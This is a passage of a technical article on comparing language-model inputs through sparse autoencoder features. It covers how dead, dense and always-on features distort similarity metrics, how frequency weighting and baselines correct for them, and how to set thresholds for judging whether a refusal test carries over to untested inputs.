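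To compare effects across concepts, Palit and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept such as toxicity in the activation vector, and used the probe's score as the output measure. For each prompt, they recorded which features of a cross-layer transcoder in Gemma 2 2B held 80% of the effect on that score. The sets for truthfulness and reasoning had an average Jaccard index below 0.07, whichever layers they compared, so the two concepts share very few of these features. For the same prompt and concept, the sets at neighboring layers had an index of about 0.9 from the early middle layers onward.

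### Dependence on the output measure

An input's effect profile depends on the chosen output. Palit and colleagues traced the same prompts twice, once for the probe's score and once for the model's next token. For toxicity, about 190 features appeared only in the trace for the probe's score, 347 only in the trace for the next token and 166 in both, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.24. The counts for the other three concepts give 0.23 to 0.29. If two profiles of the same input used different output measures, their similarity would therefore be only about a quarter.

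Each set of features mainly affected the output it was found for. Removing the features found only for the probe lowered the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing those found only for the next token changed the most likely token every time but left the toxicity score at 102. Testing whether the model recognizes harm in A and C therefore requires a different measure from testing whether it will refuse.

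The developer can use several measures of the output to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one. For example, the measure "Sorry" minus "Sure" misses a refusal that starts with "I can't". Arora and colleagues record each component's effect on the five most likely next tokens separately, and a profile for comparing inputs could similarly record separate effects on several ways of refusing and complying.

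The output measure can also be the activation of another feature. In the small model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit did not show what activates it. Mueller used that feature's activation as the output measure and found a chain of earlier features that detect single numbers, then sequences, then increasing sequences. The developer could do this with feature 6 to see whether the same earlier features activate it in A and C.

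### Redundant features

Removing features one at a time can miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the same output. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would identify neither as a cause.

Suppose A also activates feature 11, and that either feature 6 or feature 11 is enough to produce a refusal. Removing only one of them lowers m by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 3.0. On C, only feature 6 is active, with an effect of 3.0. Weighted Jaccard over these two features is 0.1/3.1, or 0.03, even though feature 6 can produce the refusal on both inputs.

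In a related case, researchers have observed backup components in language models that take over only after another component is removed. A test detects the original component, but it doesn't detect the backup until the original is removed.

Mueller suggests removing the features already found and testing the rest again, searching over groups of features, and switching on inactive features to see whether they can cause the behavior alone. Integrated gradients also help if all features move together. If m is the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1, removing either feature leaves m unchanged. When both activations rise together from 0 to 1, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each feature gets an effect of 0.5.

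It is unclear how often full redundancy occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, apart from backups, and that causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. A practical test is to simultaneously remove all the features that seem to have small effects. If the output changes by far more than the sum of their separate effects, some of them are probably redundant.

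### Effects outside the features

Some of the effect may come from the part of the activation vector that the SAE does not reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, this error accounted for up to 15% of the variance, but its share of the effect can be much larger. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a circuit in Gemma 2 2B for matching verbs to subjects. Removing the error terms destroyed the circuit's performance, and restoring a small group of features in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. The errors therefore seem to carry information that later features depend on.

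Marks and colleagues include the error as a separate term in the circuit. Its estimated effect is the dot product of the error vector and ∇ₓm, so computing it requires no extra passes. It is better to report this effect next to the similarity score than to include it in the score, because two errors can point in unrelated directions but have equally large effects, and a single "error" entry would count them as a match. If the error had an effect of 2.0 on each input in the running example, including it would raise weighted Jaccard from 0.06 to 0.29 for A and B. Reporting it separately would show that more than a third of the effect on each input is unexplained.

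### Errors in the estimates

Gradient estimates get worse as the change in activation grows. Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activation vector in different amounts. The estimates were almost exact for small additions, and nearly all had the right sign for additions as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most were off by more than half of the true effect. Removing a feature only reduces its activation to zero, so the estimates should usually be good enough to find the important features. The developer can then measure the top few directly. In question A, a single feature accounts for 88% of the effect, so one extra run checks most of the profile.

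Errors are larger when researchers trace effects from one layer's features to the next layer's. The standard method estimates how much each active feature at the next layer will change and assumes that the same features stay active. This assumption is usually wrong for TopK SAEs. Li instead estimates the change in every feature's pre-activation and then selects the k largest again. On a pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error after removing one feature from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, the error fell from 0.075 to 0.022.

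The new selection predicted features better than the standard method but predicted the output worse. Li inserted the predicted features back into the model and compared the resulting change in its preference for the correct verb form with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits with the new selection, 0.146 with the standard method, and 0.237 when predicting no change. When features switch on or off, the SAE's reconstruction appears to change more than the activation vector does, and in the real model a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test left the reconstruction error at its old value, so the excess remained. The test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs.

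An effect profile avoids this problem if the gradient goes directly from the output measure back to the chosen layer, because that path contains no SAE features that could switch on or off. Li found a similar advantage when predicting features two layers ahead. The median error was 0.053 when the calculation used only the model's own activation vectors and at least 0.884 when it passed through SAE features at the layer in between.

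## How dead, dense and always-on features distort each metric

Three of the ten features in the running example carry little information about how the questions differ. Feature 10 is dead, feature 1 is always on, and feature 2 is dense, firing on 40% of inputs. Real SAEs contain all three kinds, and how much they distort similarity scores depends on the metric.

### Dead features

A dead feature is zero in both profiles, so it adds nothing to the shared features, the union or a dot product. The number of dead features in the dictionary therefore doesn't affect the Jaccard index, the Dice score, the overlap coefficient, cosine similarity, weighted Jaccard or the effect-weighted scores.

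Dead features raise simple matching scores because the metric counts shared absence as agreement. Adding 90 more dead features to the example would raise the score for A and B from 8/10 to 98/100, and the score for A and C from 5/10 to 95/100.

Pearson correlation changes too, because it subtracts the mean activation, which every extra zero lowers. Over features 3 to 9, the correlation between A and B is −0.07. Including the dead feature 10 raises it to 0.05, and another 1,000 dead features would raise it to 0.47, which is also the ordinary cosine. Subtracting each feature's corpus average instead avoids this problem, since a dead feature's average is zero.

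Dead features also make chance overlap look rarer than it is. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, 65% of features are dead. Spreading the active features evenly over the whole dictionary, rather than over only the live features, would therefore predict about a third as many chance matches.

### Always-on and dense features in set overlap

Suppose two inputs share s features out of u that are active on at least one of them. Adding c always-on features changes the Jaccard index from s/u to

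$$\frac{s + c}{u + c}$$

With five always-on features (c = 5), a score of 2/20 = 0.10 becomes 7/25 = 0.28, while 18/20 = 0.90 becomes only 23/25 = 0.92. Dissimilar pairs gain the most, so the scores bunch together toward the top. The ranking can also change, because pairs with few active features gain more than pairs with many. A pair at 2/8 = 0.25 initially scores just below a pair at 6/23 = 0.26, but after adding the five features, the first scores 0.54 and the second 0.39.

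In a TopK SAE, always-on features take up places in the active set. If the same features always fill 5 of the 16 places, any two inputs have a Jaccard similarity of at least 5/27, or about 0.19.

Features that are dense but not always on can push the score either way. A feature that fires independently on a share p of inputs adds, on average, p² to the shared count and 2p − p² to the union. At p = 0.4, such features pull every score toward 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. Ten of them would raise the average score of the pair at 0.10 to about 0.14 and lower that of the pair at 0.90 to about 0.74.

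Dense features can be numerous enough to matter. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense features that promote or suppress next words starting with a particular letter. These were 20% of the layer's dense features, which implies a total of about 105. Since each dense feature fires on more than 10% of tokens, at least ten are active per token on average.

### Always-on features in cosine similarity

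For cosine similarity, the number of always-on features matters less than their strength. Let w be the share of a profile's squared length that comes from the always-on features. If these features have the same activations on both inputs and w is also the same, then

$$\text{cosine} = w + (1 - w) \times \text{cosine of the remaining features}$$

For A and B, w is 1,600/1,690 = 0.947, so the other features can move the cosine only between 0.947 and 1.

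Researchers encountered this problem before SAEs were common. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each entry of the activation vector contributed to the cosine similarity of randomly chosen word pairs. In one layer of the language model XLNet, a single entry out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average similarity of 0.98. In the last layer of GPT-2, three entries contributed 97%.

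The dominant entries were large and also varied a lot, so they determined which pairs looked alike, whereas a large constant entry would only have raised all the scores. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one entry from the second-to-last layer of BERT, another older model, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant entries to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. The entries responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

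### Always-on features in effect-weighted scores

Weighting by effect may not solve the problem. Suppose setting feature 1 to zero lowers the measure of refusal by 5 on each of A, B and C. Weighted Jaccard on absolute effects then rises from 0.06 to 0.47 for A and B, and from 0.82 to 0.92 for A and C. The cosine of the signed effects for A and B rises from 0.00 to 0.74.

Replacing the activation with its average is a better test. If feature 1 averages 39, its activation on A changes by 1 instead of 40. If the effect is proportional to the change, it falls from 5 to about 0.13. Weighted Jaccard then returns to 0.08 for A and B and 0.82 for A and C.

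This works less well for features that represent massive activations, which are extremely large values that many models produce at a few tokens, often including the first. Massive activations can cause most of the variance to lie along a single direction, as Delisle and Tan found in the middle layers of their models. SAEs tend to reconstruct this direction from a group of 38 to 106 features that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere. The parts that point elsewhere cancel when the features fire together. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, even if the feature represents nothing important by itself. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% as much harm as removing the whole feature.

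In an effect profile, this harm would count as importance. Delisle and Tan tested several replacement values for feature activations by checking how many of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had a counterpart in another training run. The share was 5.5% when they replaced activations with zero and 4.0% when they used the average. It was 83% when they changed a feature only where it was active and drew the new value from its other nonzero activations. The average probably did as poorly as zero because a feature that fires on few tokens has an average close to zero. In Pythia-1.4B, drawing from nonzero values gave a share of only 27.5%.

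Leaving out every feature whose direction had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with the dominant direction made the results more consistent. This excluded at most 4% of live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 then had a counterpart. The same exclusion should help with effect profiles, though nobody seems to have tested it on similarity scores.

### The first token

Massive activations can also distort set overlap, because they can fill nearly all of a token's profile with features that point at least partly along the dominant direction. At the affected tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features did so.

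The risk is greatest with pooling. Many models put the same special marker at the start of every text, and it activates the same features each time. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a family of features that activate strongly on this marker. If researchers pool by counting every feature that fires anywhere in a text, these features become always-on. Adding 64 of them would raise a pair's score from 2/20 (0.10) to 66/84 (0.79).

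Excluding the first token is easy, but it isn't always enough. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but the share stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B and above 90% in Pythia-1.4B. Researchers should therefore recompute the share after excluding the token.

They should also check whether the makers of the SAE excluded tokens with extreme activations from training. In the public Qwen Scope SAEs, for example, the reconstruction error over all tokens at one early layer was slightly higher than if the SAE had always output the average activation. Leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations reduced the error by about three quarters. Profiles taken from those tokens are probably meaningless.

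### Pairs of opposite dense features

Dense features also distort the metrics because they tend to come in pairs. Sun and colleagues found that most dense features, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, have a partner with a nearly opposite direction. They saw this in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign.

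Suppose one feature of a pair fires when a quantity is positive and the other fires when it is negative. If the quantity is 2 on one input and −2 on another, a different feature fires on each input, so the Jaccard index counts two mismatches. Cosine similarity adds 0 to its numerator, although the contribution should be −4 because the inputs are opposites on this quantity. If the values were 0.1 and −0.1, the inputs would be almost the same, but the Jaccard index would still count two mismatches for a ReLU SAE.

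Subtracting one activation from the other turns each pair back into a single signed number, which solves the problem for cosine similarity. For set overlap, researchers can count a match only if the numbers have the same sign and are both clearly nonzero.

### When a shared dense feature means different things

Some dense features in the middle layers seem to change their meaning from text to text. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of features that switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. They call these context-binding features and suggest that the model uses them to track which idea is active.

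To test this, Sun and colleagues amplified one feature of a pair while the model continued a text, then asked another language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs they list, the answer was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. They cannot rule out that the features have a general meaning that is hard to describe. But if the interpretation is right, two inputs can share such a feature, even at the same strength, without sharing any content.

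A feature's label does not show how often the feature fires. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists features that fire on more than 90% of tokens, including one that fired on over 96% and had an automatically generated label about climate change. A list of shared features should therefore show each feature's firing rate next to its label.

### The distortions side by side

| Metric | Dead features | Dense features | Always-on features |
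|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, Dice score | No change | Raise scores of unlike pairs, can lower scores of like pairs | Raise every score below 1, unlike pairs most |
| Overlap coefficient | No change | Can raise or lower the score | Raise every score below 1, small sets most |
| Simple matching | Push every score toward 1 | Little change in a large dictionary | Little change in a large dictionary |
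| Cosine similarity | No change | Large change if strong | One strong feature can decide the score |
| Pearson correlation | Move the score toward ordinary cosine | As for cosine | As for cosine |
| Cosine after subtracting corpus averages | No change | Shared absence counts as similarity | Small change unless the strength varies |
| Weighted Jaccard | No change | Change in proportion to strength | Raise the score if the strengths are similar |
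| Effect-weighted scores | No change | Depends on their effects | Raise the score if removal has the same large effect on every input |

### Remedies on the running example

The crudest remedy is a rate cutoff, which drops every feature that fires on more than a chosen share of inputs. A cutoff of 50% removes only feature 1, and a cutoff of 10% also removes feature 2.

Inverse-frequency weighting is gentler. It keeps every feature but gives feature i, with firing rate pᵢ, the weight

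$$w_i = \log\frac{1}{p_i}$$

When features are weighted, the Jaccard index is the total weight of the shared features divided by the total weight of the union. With natural logarithms, an always-on feature has a weight of 0, feature 2 has 0.92, and the features that fire on 1% of inputs have 4.61 each. For A and B, the shared features weigh 0.92 + 3 × 4.61 = 14.7 and the union weighs 0.92 + 5 × 4.61 = 24.0, so their weighted index is 0.62. For cosine similarity and weighted Jaccard, each activation is multiplied by its feature's weight before the similarity is computed.

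| Remedy | Jaccard, A–B | Jaccard, A–C | Cosine, A–B | Cosine, A–C | Weighted Jaccard, A–B | Weighted Jaccard, A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Drop feature 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Drop features 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Subtract corpus averages | | | 0.55 | 0.58 | | |

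With the remedies, A and C no longer look very similar just because they share the two most common features. But the Jaccard index and weighted Jaccard still put A closer to B, which is the wrong ranking for refusal. Cosine similarity gives the right ranking in every row, putting A slightly closer to C, and the difference is largest when only feature 1 is missing. However, most of that difference comes from feature 2, which is strong on A and C but has almost no effect on refusal.

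Timkey and van Schijndel tested other remedies on raw activations, using human ratings of word similarity. Standardization, which subtracts each entry's average and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. Subtracting the average alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries varied too much. Comparing the ranks of the entries also helped, though often less.

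The two more successful remedies, ranking and standardization, do not work well on SAE profiles. Ranks are of little use when nearly all entries are tied at zero. Standardization gives enormous weight to the rarest features, because rarely firing features have tiny standard deviations. If a feature always fires with the same strength, its standardized activation is about 10 at a firing rate of 1% and about 100 at a rate of 0.01%. Cosine similarity multiplies the two profiles' activations together, so a match on the rarer feature counts 100 times as much as a match on the more common one. With inverse-frequency weights, it counts four times as much.

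### Evidence from search

Most of the evidence on frequency weighting comes from search engines, where giving rare words more weight is an old technique. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on the vectors a search model produces for whole passages and found that the most frequent features tended to be abstract and hard to interpret. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature they show was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with an activation of 4.9, while a feature for financial and social benchmarks of 1960 had an activation of only 0.9. After weighting, the first fell to zero and the second rose to 5.8.

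Weighting also improved the search results. Park and colleagues measured how high the first correct passage ranked, where a score of 1 means it always came first. With 32 active features per passage, weighting raised the score from 0.274, for a plain dot product of the activations, to 0.343. With 128, it raised the score from 0.316 to 0.368.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain with features from individual tokens. They treated each SAE feature as a word and ranked documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. On five datasets, ranking quality averaged 0.58 with BM25 and 0.38 with a plain dot product, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Frequency weights explain only part of the gain in either study, because the full formulas also limit the influence of very strong activations and correct for document length.

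The same study offers the most direct evidence on cutoffs. Clavié and colleagues removed the most frequent features from a dictionary of 32,768 and searched again:

| Share of features removed | Number removed | Change in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 327 | −1.0% |
| 5% | 1,638 | −4.7% |
| 10% | 3,276 | −8.3% |

The top 1% of features contributed little, but many of the features just below them helped to tell documents apart. BM25 had already reduced the weight of frequent features, so removing them could not help much more. A cutoff might help an unweighted metric more. Still, the results support removing a few extreme features and weighting the rest.

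*S3-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing processing. It trains SAEs on vectors inside a language model's attention mechanism, which determines how relevant each earlier token is. To answer a question about a long document, the method scores each position in the document by the features that position shares with the question, multiplied by frequency weights, and gives the model only the best passages. Combined with keyword search, this kept 99.4% of the performance that Llama-3-8B achieved with the whole document. That figure does not isolate the effect of the weights.

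Rare features are useful in search because they are good at identifying a text's topic. But a feature that determines how the model responds could be rare or common. Frequency weighting is therefore better supported for sorting texts by subject than for judging whether a safety result carries over.

### The risk of trusting rare features

Inverse-frequency weights give the most influence to the features that fire least, and these are often the least reliable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features which do not recur when an SAE is retrained from a different random start fire less often on average than those that do. Their automatically generated descriptions also more often mention surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. As the paraphrase tests on GPT-2 showed, rare features are also more likely to switch off when only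 the wording changes.

Researchers can limit the distortion by capping the weights. For instance, they can give every feature with a firing rate below 0.1% a weight of 6.9, the weight for a rate of exactly 0.1%. They can also leave out features that fired only a handful of times in the reference corpus.

### Estimating firing rates

Cutoffs and weights are only as reliable as the firing rates they are based on. Published rates are convenient, and Sun and colleagues used those on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, for Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. For their own SAEs, they counted activations on 100 million tokens of web text. Such rates give the share of tokens on which a feature fires, but a similarity score usually needs the share of inputs on which it fires.

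The safest way to estimate firing rates is to process a reference corpus in exactly the same way as the inputs being compared. If the profiles come from the last token of a chat prompt, the rate should be the share of chat prompts on which the feature fires at the last token. A feature that responds to the formatting at the end of a user's message might fire on 0.01% of tokens in web text but at the last token of every chat prompt. The web rate would give it a weight of 9.2, more than any other feature in the example, when its weight should be 0.

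The corpus also has to be broad. The refusal feature might fire on 80% of harmful requests. If the developer estimated rates only on those requests, the feature's weight would drop from 4.61 to 0.22, and the weighted Jaccard index for A and C would fall from 0.19 to 0.05. A 50% cutoff would delete the feature. The developer can avoid this by using a sample of ordinary requests that includes harmful ones in roughly the proportion that real users send.

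A sample of 10,000 inputs is large enough to weight features of moderate frequency. A feature that fires on 1% of inputs will fire about 100 times, which gives its rate to within about 10% and its weight to within about 2%. A feature that never fires in the sample would get an infinite weight, so Park and colleagues add 1 to the number of passages on which each feature fires.

Researchers who use ready-made search software should check its weighting formula. The version of BM25 in *Latent Terms* weights each feature by log((1 − p)/p), apart from a small correction, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the feature fires. This weight is negative for features that fire on more than half of all inputs. Negative weights can push a Jaccard index below 0 or above 1, so these features should get a weight of 0.

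### Whether to remove dense features

The argument for removing dense features is that they hide the differences researchers are looking for and can also create irrelevant ones. For example, features that track position can make two prompts with the same request look different just because one has a longer opening sentence.

The argument against removing dense features is that the model uses them. Near the output of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a pair whose combined activation closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair made the model more certain, but this effect largely disappeared when they also froze the step that rescales the activation vector before the output. This suggests that the model uses the pair to control its confidence through that step. A developer should want to know if a model is confident on a tested input but very uncertain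 on an untested one, and a 10% cutoff would hide that difference.

The letter features could also matter for refusals. One of them promotes words that begin with "I" and fires on 13% of tokens. Many refusals start with "I can't", so a difference in this feature at the start of an answer might be an early sign that the model will refuse only one of the two requests.

A cutoff also deletes different information at different layers. Dense features mostly track position and word type in the early layers, the ideas in a text in the middle layers, and the upcoming output in the last ones. Removing them is therefore riskiest near the output. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Nobody can yet say in general how much useful information a cutoff removes.

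Since neither keeping nor removing dense features is safe, researchers should report the score both ways, using a cutoff chosen before seeing the results. For A and B, they would report a Jaccard index of 0.71 with all features and 0.60 without those that fire on more than 10% of inputs. They should also report how many features the cutoff removed from each profile.

If removing the dense features lowers the score sharply, they produced much of the similarity. If the score rises, the inputs differ mainly in those features. The developer can then put both requests in the same surrounding text, which removes most differences in position, and measure the effects of any dense features that still differ.

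## Setting the threshold for calling two inputs alike

A developer who reports a Jaccard index of 0.60 still has to decide whether that is high enough to call two inputs alike. No single threshold works for every setup, because scores shift with the layer, the dictionary width, the L0, the pooling method and the model. For example, if we applied a threshold of 0.6 to the results in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, the average Serbian sentence would count as alike in its two scripts in Gemma but not in Llama.

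Developers need to set the threshold from similarity scores measured under their own settings, using both pairs that are alike and pairs that should not count as alike. The latter form the unrelated-pair baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can make almost any two inputs look similar.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose we draw two inputs independently from the same population. A feature with firing rate pᵢ is active on both with probability pᵢ², so the expected number of shared features is

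$$S = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If each profile has L0 active features on average, the expected Jaccard index is about S/(2·L0 − S). This table uses a dictionary of 16,384 features and an L0 of 22. Only the firing rates change from row to row.

| Firing rates | Expected shared features | Approximate Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| All features equal | 0.03 | 0.0007 |
| Ten features at 40%, the rest equal | 1.6 | 0.04 |
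| Five always-on features, the rest equal | 5.0 | 0.13 |
| Five always-on, ten at 40%, the rest equal | 6.6 | 0.18 |

Five always-on features raise the chance score almost 200-fold, to 0.13. This equals the average that Karne measured for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Five such features would therefore be enough to produce the measured overlap, though this doesn't show that they caused it.

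Features fire at very different rates. If they all fired equally often, a feature active on one text would have about a 0.13% chance of being active on an unrelated one. In Karne's test of missed meanings, however, the content-labeled features fired on unrelated English sentences in 22% of cases at layer 16 and 5.5% at layer 53. These figures are somewhat high for features in general, because requiring a feature to fire in both English and Russian favors common ones.

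### Which baseline to use

The simplest baseline assumes that all features are active equally often. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) translated the activations of several language models into one shared space, so that a single SAE with 32,768 features could read all of them. When two models processed the same text, their sets of 32 active features had an average Jaccard index between 0.59 and 0.61. The paper compares this with a random overlap of about 0.001. The scores are high enough that a stricter baseline would probably not change the conclusion. But unrelated texts can easily score 0.05, which is 50 times this random baseline.

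Kim and colleagues use a better control in another experiment in the same paper, in which a tool describes an activation in words and then tries to reconstruct it from the description. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.87 with the correct activation and about 0.33 with an activation from a different input, whereas random vectors of that size would score close to zero. They then rescaled the results so that the mismatched input counted as 0% and the best available result as 100%. Developers can rescale similarity scores in the same way, with unrelated pairs at 0% and paraphrases at 100%, which makes results from different models easier to compare.

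A rate-matched baseline keeps each feature's firing rate. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used one when comparing features from a compact type of SAE with those of a standard SAE. Mendoza-Smith matched each compact feature to the standard feature that fired on the most similar set of tokens, and called the compact feature "novel" if their Jaccard index was below 0.1. In the most compact version, 85% of features were novel. But 97% of random token sets of the same sizes also counted as novel, because rarely firing features seldom overlap with anything. Between two standard SAEs that differed only in random initialization, 68% of features were novel, so the compact design accounts for about 17 percentage points of the 85%.

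To build a rate-matched baseline for inputs, researchers can simulate pairs of profiles by switching each feature on at random with its own firing rate. The simulated pairs share the correct number of features on average, since the formula for S does not require features to fire independently, but the spread around that average is wrong. Suppose ten features each fire on 40% of inputs. If they fire independently, two inputs share 1.6 of them on average and almost never share all ten. If they always fire together, perhaps because all ten respond to English, the average is still 1.6, but 16% of pairs share all ten. When each input has 22 active features, sharing those ten alone gives a Jaccard index of 10/34, or 0.29. The threshold depends on the highest scores among unrelated pairs, where the simulation is least accurate.

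Real pairs preserve the way features fire together. They work best when they match the pairs of interest in everything except the property being tested. Karne's test of shared meaning came close to this, because the Russian paraphrase and the unrelated Russian sentence were in the same language and script and had similar lengths. The baseline for changing the script was less closely matched, because it paired a Serbian sentence with an unrelated Russian one and so differed from the main comparison in language as well as meaning.

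| Baseline | What it accounts for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets, equal rates | Dictionary size and L0 | Common features and everything below |
| Random sets, real firing rates | Also dense and always-on features | Features that fire together and everything below |
| Random real pairs | Also features that fire together | Shared length, format or language |
| Real pairs matched for length, format and language | Also these surface properties | Shared topic |
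| Real pairs matched for topic as well | Also the topic | Any other property the pairs happen to share |

Even carefully chosen unrelated pairs can share a topic by chance. In Karne's data, 30% of the sentences were about travel and 26% about science and technology, so roughly one in five random pairs would share a broad topic.

### Collecting pairs and testing a threshold

The whole procedure has five steps:

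1. Fix the metric and every setting that affects the scores.
2. Collect pairs that are alike and matched pairs that are not. Divide the inputs into two groups, so that no input appears in both.
3. Score the pairs in the first group. For each possible threshold, calculate the false match rate, which is the share of unlike pairs that reach it, and the true match rate, which is the share of alike pairs that reach it.
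4. Choose a threshold using these two rates, the costs of the two kinds of error, and how common alike pairs are in practice.
5. Apply the threshold unchanged to the second group, and report the rates found there.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used a similar procedure to compare features of image models. Li removed a feature from one SAE and, separately, the most similar feature from another SAE trained on the same layer. Li counted the two as equivalent if their effects on the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect. To predict equivalence without measuring the output, Li fitted two thresholds on 2,560 pairs from one setting, 0.96 for the cosine of the decoder directions and 0.71 for the cosine of the encoder rows.

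Li then applied these thresholds unchanged to three new settings, each with a different layer, model or dictionary width. The predictions were wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in each setting. Between 12% and 70% of pairs were equivalent, so always predicting "not equivalent" would have been wrong for at least 12% of pairs. Li had also decided in advance how far matched pairs had to outperform control pairs, which prevents a researcher from counting any small difference as a success.

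Paraphrases are the easiest source of alike pairs, but they need checking. Karne discarded any paraphrase that a separate language model scored below 0.80 for similarity to the original, and native speakers then checked the rest. Two validators who judged the same 100 pairs agreed on whether to accept or correct a paraphrase in 100% of cases for English, 89% for Russian and 77% for Serbian. If one in ten pairs labeled alike is not really alike, even a good threshold will appear to miss about 10% of them. The similarity filter could have the opposite effect and make the true match rate look better, because it removes the paraphrases that are hardest to recognize.

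Someone sorting texts by meaning can use paraphrases as the alike pairs. For the safety argument, the developer needs alike pairs that the model handles in the same way. The unlike pairs should include difficult cases such as A and B, which share a subject but which the model treats differently. If every unlike pair combined A with a question about the weather or train times, almost any threshold would separate the unlike pairs from the alike ones, and B might then pass as a match for A.

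*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) selects pairs of images that are very similar overall but differ clearly in one SAE feature. Their ordinary embeddings must be more similar than those of 99% of random pairs, and the feature's activation on one image must be at most 15% of its activation on the other. A developer could likewise search for pairs of questions that differ mainly in the refusal feature.

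Testing difficult pairs may show that the metric itself is unsuitable. On the active sets in the running example, the Jaccard index is 0.71 for A and B and 0.38 for A and C, so any threshold low enough to accept C also accepts B. Weighted Jaccard on effects gives 0.06 and 0.82, so any threshold between those values would accept C and reject B.

Developers comparing several metrics should give each its own threshold. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares SAE activations with raw activations as ways to detect changes in an edited model. It sets a separate threshold for each on the same calibration data, then tests both on the same models and questions.

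### Balancing the two kinds of error

A threshold should be judged by both error rates, because a useless test can do very well on one of them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) calls them the null acceptance rate and the positive acceptance rate. It gives the example of a test that accepts a simplified model of a physical system if the model can predict its own future states. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, and such a model passed the test for 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

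The same paper tests a rule for accepting a proposed mapping between the activations of two language models. The rule required either a good reconstruction or a score above 0.5 on linear CKA, a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are. It accepted 12 of 20 mappings that should have failed. Linear CKA does not depend on the mapping, so it stayed the same even when the researchers rotated the mapping at random.

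This example shows how the two rates determine a threshold. It assumes that Jaccard scores follow normal distributions, with a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.08 for unrelated pairs, and a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.12 for alike pairs. The means come from Karne's unrelated and same-meaning pairs in English and Russian, but the standard deviations and the normal shape are invented. The last three columns describe 1,000 new pairs, of which 50 (5%) are truly alike.

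| Threshold | False match rate | True match rate | Alike pairs flagged | Unlike pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 88% | 44 | 63 | 41% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 77% | 39 | 16 | 71% |
| 0.35 | 0.3% | 63% | 32 | 3 | 92% |
| 0.40 | 0.04% | 47% | 23 | 0 | 99% |

With 22 active features per input, a threshold of 0.25 requires at least 9 shared features and a threshold of 0.35 requires at least 12. The higher threshold more than doubles the share of flagged pairs that are truly alike, but the developer misses 18 of the 50 alike pairs instead of 6.

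At a threshold of 0.25, most flagged pairs are wrong even though the false match rate is only 6.7%, because there are 19 unlike pairs for every alike one. If half the pairs were alike, 93% of flagged pairs would be correct at the same threshold. Researchers often test on equal numbers of alike and unlike pairs, so their results can look much better than those a developer would see in practice. The developer should estimate how common alike pairs are from a random sample of real ones.

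The best threshold also depends on how serious each kind of error is. In the safety argument, a false match means treating an untested input as safe, while a missed match only means running another test. If each false match counts as ten missed matches, the error totals at the four thresholds are about 640, 170, 47 and 30, so 0.40 is the best of the four. A researcher collecting candidates for a person to review may care more about missed matches. If each missed match counts as ten false ones, 0.25 is the best of the four.

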